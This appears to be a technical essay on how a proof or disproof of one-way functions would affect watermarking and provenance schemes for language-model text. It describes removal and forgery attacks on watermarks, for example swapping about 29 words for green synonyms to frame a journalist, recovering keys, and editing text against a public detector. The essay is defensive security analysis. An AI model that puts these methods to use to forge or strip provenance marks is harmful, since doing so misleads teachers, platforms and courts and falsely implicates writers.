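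No watermark that reuses a short key could be undetectable, except to weak attackers. Ghentiyala and Guruswami prove, without any assumption, that their code hides from attackers with little memory. They suggest that a future version might withstand attackers with about n⁵ bits of memory, where n is the codeword's length in bits. For a 17,000-bit codeword, that would be roughly 180 exabytes. Nothing would change in this respect for green lists, Aaronson's watermark or the watermark that reuses a long random list, which Wang and Shang point out are already detectable in the formal sense.

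How well a pseudorandom code resists editing depends on who does the editing. Random errors only lower the number of parity checks that hold, by an amount that can be calculated. Attackers who know the checks can do much more damage. Suppose a 2,000-bit codeword has 1,000 checks of five positions each, and 664 of them hold. By flipping positions that belong to several satisfied checks at once, an attacker could bring the count down to 500, the number expected in random text, with about 50 flips. Christ and Gunn did not claim that their codes withstand such an attacker. Alrabiah and colleagues do claim this for theirs, but that protection depends on LPN and would be lost without one-way functions. The permuted codes would still tolerate their small share of edits, because that guarantee holds even if the attacker has the key.

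Forgery would become much easier, even for schemes that aren't designed to prevent it. Anyone can already get a long new text flagged under the Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme by pasting in a marked passage. But as long as F is pseudorandom, the forger has to copy a genuine seed word for word, because they can't predict the numbers F produces from any other seed. Without one-way functions, a forger who has the model could recover a working key from marked responses and use it to mark new text without copying any of them.

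One-time keys prevent this because each list of random numbers is independent of everything except the response it marked. Consider a forger who has one marked response made of fair-coin digits and writes a text that agrees with it in a share a of the positions. The forged text scores on average

1 + (2a − 1) ln 2

per digit. An unrelated text agrees in about half the positions and scores 1, the same as unmarked text. A higher score requires a text that resembles the real response, however much computing power the forger has. The detector has to be private, though. If it showed forgers its scores, they could change one digit at a time and work out the secret numbers.

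A text can match a company's log of its model's output only if the model wrote something similar, so outsiders can't forge a match. But outsiders could no longer check that the company hadn't altered its log, because even after publishing a hash of the log, the company could find a different version with the same hash.

### Honest writers and deliberate forgers

An essay that a student writes without AI doesn't depend on the watermark key, so faster ways of inverting functions wouldn't make a false accusation more likely. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* notes that existing schemes typically achieve soundness even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

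A deliberate forger, by contrast, would need few changes. About 100 of the tokens in a 200-token passage of ordinary text are green, and a detector that flags z-scores above 4 needs 129. Someone who knew the lists could take a journalist's article, replace about 29 red words in such a passage with green synonyms, and circulate the result as proof that the journalist uses a chatbot. (Each replacement also changes the list for the next word, so the forger would have to choose them with some care.)

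Forgery would make online platforms flag many more human-written posts. A platform that checks 100 million human-written posts a day, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, wrongly flags about 100. If forgers also add the mark to 10,000 real people's posts and repost them, 99% of the flagged human-written posts carry a forged mark, even though the detector's false-alarm rate on text that forgers haven't altered is still one in a million.

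Courts would be worse off than teachers, because the parties to a lawsuit often have a reason to forge evidence. A mark on a defamatory text would no longer show that a particular company's model wrote it, and a company whose model did write it could blame a forger. For teachers, a flagged essay would still be strong evidence, because students hand in their own essays and have no reason to add a mark to honest work. The absence of a flag would mean little, since a student with a working key could edit the text until the detector no longer flagged it.

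Even today, soundness doesn't protect every honest writer, because it covers only text written independently of the key. Someone who reads a marked answer and thoroughly rewrites it has not met that condition. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* also warns that human writing may become correlated with watermark keys as marked text spreads. Unforgeability would protect these writers if their text was far enough from anything the model wrote, but a proof that one-way functions don't exist would remove that guarantee.

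### From a proof to an attack

Mathematicians can prove that an algorithm exists without finding it. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on graph minors implies that there is a fast test for whether a network can be laid out in space without any knotted loops. The test checks for a finite list of forbidden patterns, but their work doesn't identify the patterns. Attackers would learn from a similar proof about one-way functions that a method of inverting F exists, but not what it is.

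In principle, attackers would have one method. They could run all possible programs in parallel, giving more time to the shorter ones, and check each proposed answer by computing the function until they found a correct one. Levin showed that this search is slower than the best program by only a constant factor, but if the best program is 1,000 bits long, that factor is around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Even this method can fail if the proof shows only that each input length has its own suitable program, as in the version of the theory that Chakraborty and colleagues use.

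A proof might instead supply a program that is efficient by the formal definition but too slow to use in practice. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that takes n²⁰ steps on an n-bit key would need 2¹⁴⁰, so it would be slower than trying every key. An attack that takes n¹⁰ steps would need only 2⁷⁰, which a supercomputer could do, but the operator could raise the number of steps back to 2¹²⁸ by using a key of about 7,100 bits. The same defence against an attack that takes n³ steps would require a key of about 870 gigabytes. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

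A fast attack would be a disaster for banks and software companies before it threatened watermarks. Digital signatures authenticate payments and software updates, and a forged update could take over any machine that installed it, including the servers that hold an AI company's watermark keys. These targets are worth more money than watermarks and are easier to attack, because inverting a function takes longer when the function takes longer to compute, and the impersonation attack on a watermark inverts a function that runs the whole language model.

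Breaking a watermark could take far more computation than breaking a cipher. If inverting a function took the square of its running time, breaking a cipher that takes 10,000 steps would take 100 million steps, which is less than a second on a laptop. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so writing 20 responses of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The square of that is 1.6 × 10³¹, which would take a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second about 500,000 years. Attackers might find shortcuts, but they would have little reason to attack the watermark first.

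### Which key lengths would be unsafe?

A function is one-way only if every efficient attacker fails at all large enough input lengths. An attacker who succeeds at infinitely many lengths therefore shows that it isn't one-way, even if those lengths are very far apart. Theoretical results about what attackers can do without one-way functions may likewise guarantee success only at infinitely many lengths. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* sets aside the possibility that algorithms are fast at some input sizes and not at others, which would bounce people "from world to world as technology advanced".

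An operator couldn't exploit this gap by switching from 128-bit to 129-bit keys. If attackers can invert every efficiently computable function on 10,000-bit inputs, they can also invert functions with shorter inputs by padding the inputs to that length. The attack takes as long as on a full-length input, but if attackers can run it, all the shorter keys are unsafe. There could still be a long range of safe lengths between 10,000 bits and the next unsafe length. A disproof would rule out a safe key length for every operator only if it gave an attack that works at all large enough lengths.

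### Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland

One-way functions do not exist in three of Impagliazzo's worlds, and a watermark that reuses a short key is equally vulnerable in all three if attackers have the model. The operator picks the key at random, so attackers only need a method that works on typical keys. Heuristica and Pessiland have hard problems, but the operator can't use them because it can't efficiently generate a hard problem together with its solution.

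Algorithmica and Pessiland differ in what an attacker with a working key can do. Suppose an attacker wants to remove the mark from an essay with as few word changes as possible, while a grading program still gives the essay at least 90 out of 100. The attacker can easily check a proposed set of changes, so finding one is an NP problem. In Algorithmica, a computer could quickly find the smallest set. In Pessiland, the attacker could still change words one by one and test the result, but finding the smallest set might be infeasible. A forger who wanted a particular false statement to pass with the fewest odd word choices would face a similar problem.

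Heuristica is close to Algorithmica here, since an attacker mostly deals with typical texts. It may be less convenient when each problem is built from the answer to the previous one. Impagliazzo imagines that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. If the first problem takes time T to think up and 2T to solve, the second takes 3T to think up, because that includes the time spent on the first, and 6T to solve. The total triples with every round, so 20 rounds take about 3.5 billion times T. In Algorithmica, a problem's history doesn't affect how long it takes to solve.

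Attackers in Algorithmica could also find a key without the model, by searching for one that makes the detector accept the responses they have collected. Keeping the watermark's design secret would not help much. Impagliazzo argues that a learning program could reconstruct a secret code's algorithm from a few messages and their encrypted versions.

### Quantum cryptography without one-way functions

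Quantum computers might make some cryptography possible even if ordinary one-way functions don't exist. In 2021 William Kretschmer described an oracle world that has no one-way functions, even for quantum computers, but does have quantum states that are easy to prepare and look random to every efficient observer. Tomoyuki Morimae and Takashi Yamakawa then used such states to build one-time signatures and commitments, the digital version of a sealed envelope.

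Quantum states are no use for watermarking text, because they would not survive people copying, printing or retyping it. A watermark needs cryptography whose outputs are ordinary strings. *Quantum-Computable One-Way Functions without One-Way Functions* (Kretschmer, Qian and Tal, 2024) describes an oracle world where such cryptography exists even though P equals NP. It has pseudorandom functions with ordinary inputs and outputs that only quantum computers can evaluate.

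The oracle hides a table of random bits, each represented by a pair of functions. If the bit is 0, the functions are independent. If it is 1, the first function is correlated with the second's Fourier transform, a mathematical operation that quantum computers can do very quickly. A quantum computer can tell the two cases apart with a few queries, but an ordinary computer can't, even though it can solve every NP problem. The secret key specifies which part of the table to use, and quantum attackers can't find the right part among exponentially many.

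The Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme needs exactly such a function. The marking software and the detector would both use a quantum computer to evaluate F, and the watermark would be undetectable even to quantum attackers. A service that writes a billion 1,000-token responses a day would need about 200 million quantum evaluations a second. More fundamentally, no one has a real function to replace the oracle. Kretschmer and colleagues know of no concrete problem that is easy for quantum computers and a good candidate for staying hard for ordinary ones if P equals NP.

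Two papers from autumn 2026 describe worlds with even fewer cryptographic tools. *The Breakdown of Classical Minicrypt Equivalences in the Quantum-Computation Classical-Communication Model* (Chen, Wang and Xie, 2026) includes a world where not even quantum computers can evaluate a one-way function, yet one-time signatures on ordinary messages exist. A quantum computer there can produce random puzzles with their answers, and can check any answer, but it can't choose which puzzle it gets, and the chance of getting a particular one is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the puzzle's length in bits. An ordinary program can repeat a puzzle by reusing the same random bits, but a quantum measurement has no such bits to reuse. The usual secret-key watermark would therefore fail, because its detector must recompute the numbers that the marking software used.

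A company could still sign its answers in a world that had signatures but no one-way functions, because a signature has to be checkable but doesn't have to come out the same each time. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (Barhoush and Behera, 2026) shows that even public-key encryption with non-quantum keys and messages can exist in an oracle world without quantum-computable one-way functions. That suggests another kind of watermark, in which the software encrypts the word "marked" afresh for each response and hides the result in its choice of words. The encrypted word would have to look like random bits, and the software would need some way to protect it from editing.

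None of this gives a provider anything to install. According to *Quantum Cryptography and Hardness of Non-Collapsing Measurements* (2025), one of the field's most significant goals is to base one-way puzzles, the quantum counterpart of one-way functions, on a plausible assumption that doesn't imply one-way functions. If the proof that one-way functions don't exist also covered quantum-computable functions, it would rule out the Kretschmer–Qian–Tal approach, but not necessarily the other two.

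### What a provider could still run

Logs and watermarks with one-time keys would still work, but the provider would have to store a record for every response. If the disproof came with a fast attack, the provider would also have to protect those records without cryptography. Impagliazzo points out that in Algorithmica any file reachable over an insecure network is effectively public. The provider would therefore have to keep its log or keys on guarded machines with no outside connection and carry new records to them on disks. A published hash would no longer prove that the log was unaltered, so the provider could instead leave a copy of each day's disk with a notary, who would be able to read everything on it.

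A mark like SynthID-Text would still be useful where nobody is trying to defeat it. A company could use one to keep most of its own output out of its training data, since a few missed or forged texts would do little harm. The company should keep the detector private, because anyone who can test texts freely can edit a text until the result changes, without inverting any function. A private detector would not stop an attacker who had both the model and a fast way to invert functions.

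The provider could limit the damage by giving every customer an independent random key. It would have to store the keys, because attackers could recover a master key used to derive them, but a billion 256-bit keys take up only 32 gigabytes. Attackers who studied the responses they received would learn only their own keys, and any text they forged would be traced to their own accounts. To frame another customer, they would need enough of that customer's marked text to recover the key. The detector would have to try a billion keys on every text, so it would need a much stricter threshold for each key and would miss more short texts.

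## What a proof that one-way functions exist would and would not settle

A proof that one-way functions exist would remove the only unproved assumption behind several provenance schemes. The Christ–Gunn–Zamir watermark would be undetectable, sound, and complete for unedited text with enough entropy. Digital signatures would also exist, so no efficient attacker without the signing key could forge signed metadata or a publicly checkable watermark. We could write these schemes down even if the proof were nonconstructive, because Levin's function is one-way if any function is. Only Minicrypt and Cryptomania would remain possible among Impagliazzo's five worlds.

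### Asymptotic and concrete security

Asymptotic security describes how the computation needed for an attack grows with key length, while concrete security describes how much is needed at a particular key length, which is what a company needs to know. The definition of a one-way function is purely asymptotic. Suppose f is one-way, and let g be a function that returns any input shorter than a million bits unchanged and applies f to longer ones. Anyone can invert g on every input that a company is likely to use. But g is still one-way, because changing a function on finitely many input lengths does not affect whether it meets the definition.

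A proof would therefore have no direct bearing on AES or SHA-256, which come in fixed sizes. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses they disclosed in December "have always existed", and a proof that one-way functions exist would not remove them.

To cover AES-128, a further theorem would have to show, for example, that no attack with fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps can find the key. It is hard to see where such a proof would start. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, quotes a Bletchley Park codebreaker's remark that cryptography is "a mixture of mathematics and muddle", and argues that ciphers and hash functions contain far more muddle than public-key systems. Muddle means there is little structure for attackers to exploit or for mathematicians to build a proof on.

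### The cost of starting from any one-way function

A company could instead try to build its watermark from the function in the proof. It would first have to turn that function into a pseudorandom generator, and the general method for doing so is extremely inefficient. Holenstein and Sinha (2012), in *Constructing a Pseudorandom Generator Requires an Almost Linear Number of Calls*, analyzed the original construction by Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby. They found that if the one-way function takes n bits, the generator needs a seed of about n⁸ bits and runs the function about n¹² times, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

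For n = 256, the seed would be 2⁶⁴ bits long, which is about 2.3 million terabytes. Running the generator once would mean running the function 2⁹⁶ times, which would take about 2,500 years at 10¹⁸ times a second.

Later constructions reduced both the seed length and the number of runs to about n³, which for n = 256 means a two-megabyte seed and 17 million runs of the one-way function. A watermark also needs the tree construction that turns a generator into a pseudorandom function. With 128-bit inputs, evaluating the pseudorandom function once uses the generator 128 times. If each use doubles the seed, that takes about 2.1 billion runs of the one-way function. At 10,000 steps per run, a processor that does a billion steps a second would need about six hours.

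One leaf holds two megabytes of random-looking bits, enough to mark a whole 1,000-token response. But the detector isn't given the point where the opening of the response ends and the marked part begins, so it has to compute a separate leaf for each of 17,000 possibilities. On the same processor, checking one text would take nearly 12 years.

These figures are still too optimistic, because the security proofs guarantee less security for the generator than they assume for the one-way function. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof turns any attack on the generator into an attack on the one-way function that takes n¹⁰ times as long. For n = 256, that factor is 2⁸⁰. To guarantee that the generator resists attacks of 2⁸⁰ steps, the company would need a one-way function that resists attacks of 2¹⁶⁰ steps. That would probably require a longer input, which would slow everything down further. The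 problem would be even worse with Levin's function.

Theorists might find a faster construction. Holenstein and Sinha proved that any black-box construction must run the one-way function at least about n/log n times, which is only about 32 times for n = 256. They suggest that a very efficient construction might make it practical to base encryption on a one-way function when someone wants an especially strong guarantee. Speed also depends on which function the proof covers. If it is a permutation, each run adds one random-looking bit to the output, so 512 runs double a 512-bit seed. Reaching a leaf then takes about 65,000 runs, or less than a second.

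*Counting Unpredictable Bits* (Mazor and Pass, 2023) gives a pseudorandom generator designed for a simpler proof rather than speed, but it is built from a one-way function that resists even attackers with a separate program for each input length. A proof that one-way functions exist might not cover such attackers.

### Hardness just above polynomial time

A function can be one-way even if attacks on it take only slightly more than polynomial time. The proof might establish no more than that. The table shows what four possible lower bounds would guarantee, with logarithms to base 2 unless marked ln:

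| Proved minimum number of steps | Steps at n = 256 | Input length that guarantees 2¹²⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| e^((ln n)^(4/3)) | About 18,000 | 3.6 trillion bits |
| n^(log n) | 2⁶⁴ | About 2,550 bits |
| 2^√n | 2¹⁶ | 16,384 bits |
| 2^(n/2) | 2¹²⁸ | 256 bits |

At n = 256, log n is 8, so n^(log n) is 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion steps. A chip that does a trillion steps a second would need about seven months. A determined attacker could afford a thousand such chips, which would need about five hours.

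The first row has the same form as the lower bound for the permanent that Aaronson reports from Anthropic, with the hidden constant set to 1. So even a celebrated proof of hardness can guarantee very little at practical sizes. If a one-way function came with a bound of this form, a key would need to be about 450 gigabytes to guarantee that an attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps.

The result in the third row is asymptotically stronger than the one in the second, but it guarantees far less at n = 256 and doesn't catch up until n = 65,536.

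A company could respond to a weak bound by using longer keys. If the bound were n^(log n), a key of about 2,550 bits would be enough, which is practical for a function used on its own. But a generator that needs a seed of n³ bits would then need a seed of about two gigabytes. A further theorem with a bound like 2^(n/2) would solve this part of the problem.

All these bounds are minimums, so the best attack on the function might take far longer than anyone could prove. A company would probably still choose key lengths as it does now, by looking at the best known attacks and adding a margin.

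Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster only for inputs too large to matter. Martin reports that the cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's quantum attack on lattices called it galactic. A proof of security could likewise apply only to inputs too large to matter.

### Text that people edit

Even a strong proof that an efficient function is one-way wouldn't settle whether a watermark can be both undetectable and resistant to editing. Black-box constructions can't turn one-way functions into pseudorandom codes that tolerate a constant rate of errors, so an operator would still have to assume something like the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN).

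If someone instead proved that LPN with a constant share of wrong answers is hard for attackers who run for 2^O(√n) steps, Christ and Gunn's code would need no further assumption. Its public-key version would also exist, so we would live in Cryptomania. A proof only that one-way functions exist would not rule out Minicrypt, where public-key codes can't exist.

A proof that one-way functions exist would establish only part of the security of some designs. The unforgeable scheme in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* hides a digital signature inside a pseudorandom code. The operator publishes both of the code's keys and keeps only the signing key secret. The proof would establish that secure signatures exist, but the code that carries them would still depend on another assumption. A provider that wanted edit resistance without an extra assumption could keep a log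 or use one-time keys.

### Problems that no hardness proof removes

Four other problems would remain even if every assumption behind watermarking became a theorem.

Watermarks work only on unpredictable (high-entropy) text, however strong their cryptography. Suppose a student asks a model to answer 20 true-or-false questions, and the model is 99% sure of each answer. By a formula that He and colleagues derived, a watermark that doesn't change the answers and has a false-alarm rate of one in a million must miss about 99.9% of these quizzes. This limit is already proven, so no further theorem, including a proof that one-way functions exist, can remove it. The practical remedy is to supervise students while they take the quiz.

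Every proof for a secret-key watermark assumes the key is secret. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and every server that marks text needs access to it. An employee who copied it could recognise the company's marked text, remove the mark or forge it.

The main remedies for key theft are practical. If a company combines several keyed functions by XOR and keeps each key on a separate server, a thief has to break into all the servers. Schneier suggests a similar arrangement for encryption, with pieces of a key coming from several servers. The company could also change its keys regularly, though it would have to keep the old ones to check old text.

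Signatures allow a better remedy, and one-way functions are enough to build it. A company can prepare a signing key for each day, certify all the public keys in advance, and delete each signing key at the end of its day. Someone who breaks in on Friday could then sign false statements dated Friday or later, but couldn't backdate one to Thursday.

**Unlimited detector queries.** The definition of undetectability assumes the attacker has no access to a detector. Anyone with access can submit a few of a model's answers to find out whether the model is watermarked. Detectors are also becoming more widely available. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, note that Google already lets the public check images for its watermark and that Anthropic has announced an API for detecting its text watermark.

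Lee and Chang study image watermarks that hide a pseudorandom codeword in the generator's starting numbers. An earlier defence disguised the codeword with a secret rotation of those numbers. Lee and Chang attack this defence by adding random noise to many copies of a marked image and submitting them all to the detector. The noise in the rejected copies gives information about the rotation. Recovering the full rotation takes at least about d² queries for d starting numbers, or 268 million when d is 16,384. Someone with 1,000 accounts, each limited to 1,000 queries a day, would need about nine months. Even a partial attack did much better than guessing.

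Further theorems can help here. Lee and Chang designed a watermark that uses a new rotation for every image, and proved that an attacker who submits all queries in one batch gains almost nothing over someone who adds random noise √2 times as large. The proof relies on a pseudorandom code, so one-way functions alone wouldn't be enough. For text, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* already allows for such queries in its definition of robustness.

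A proof that one-way functions exist would not stop someone from editing a text until the detector no longer flags it. A student who rewrote a 50-sentence essay one sentence at a time, checking the detector after each change, would need at most 50 queries. Limiting access to the detector makes this harder, but a public detector has to answer some queries.

The software that draws the tokens adds the watermarks described here. Anyone who has a model's weights can replace that software with an ordinary sampling program, which adds no watermark. Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, of which models wrote 400, and 100 of those 400 came from models without a watermark. A perfect watermark detector flags 300 essays, and one in seven of the remaining 700 was also written by a model.

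A proof that one-way functions exist would not help detect text from an unmarked model. Such text has nothing to do with the key, so a sound detector must treat it like text that a person wrote. Laws that require providers to mark their output reduce the number of unmarked models, but they can't affect copies of weights that people have already downloaded. A school would learn more by asking students for their drafts or talking to them about their essays.

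### How much the proof would matter

A proof that one-way functions exist would change little for a company that runs a watermark. The company would keep using AES or SHA-256, because an alternative with proven security would be slower and might guarantee less at the same key length. Its keys could still leak, and users could still switch to models without watermarks. The proof would also remove only a small doubt, since most experts already believe that one-way functions exist.

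The proof would matter more after a cipher had failed, because at present nobody can rule out that every replacement would fail too. In a 2018 essay, Schneier describes hypothetical aliens whose mathematics breaks every cipher, leaving people with only one-time pads. He can't imagine this happening to ciphers like AES, but says that proving it impossible is one of the great open problems in computer science. A proof that one-way functions exist would rule out this scenario, at least for long enough keys and attackers limited to the kind of computer the proof covers.

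This reassurance could soon be useful, because Aaronson expects the AI systems that are proving lower bounds to also find algorithms that break deployed cryptosystems. *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier 2026) describes a disagreement about how far such attacks will go. The cryptographer Matthew Green fears that AI will far outperform people at attacking ciphers of every kind, while Schneier trusts the large safety margins that designers build in. A proof that one-way functions exist wouldn't settle which of them is right about AES, because it would show only that some function stays secure if its keys are long enough.

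A company would benefit more from a proof about a particular function at a particular key length than from a proof that one-way functions exist. Goldwasser hopes that AI will help discover "fundamental limits on what is required to break cryptosystems" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser, who helped invent pseudorandom functions and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, also argues that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny. Surviving scrutiny will remain the only evidence that AES and SHA-256 are secure until someone proves a concrete bound on how hard they are to break. A proof that one-way functions exist would show that this kind of cryptography is possible, but its practical value would depend mostly on whether its methods led to such bounds.
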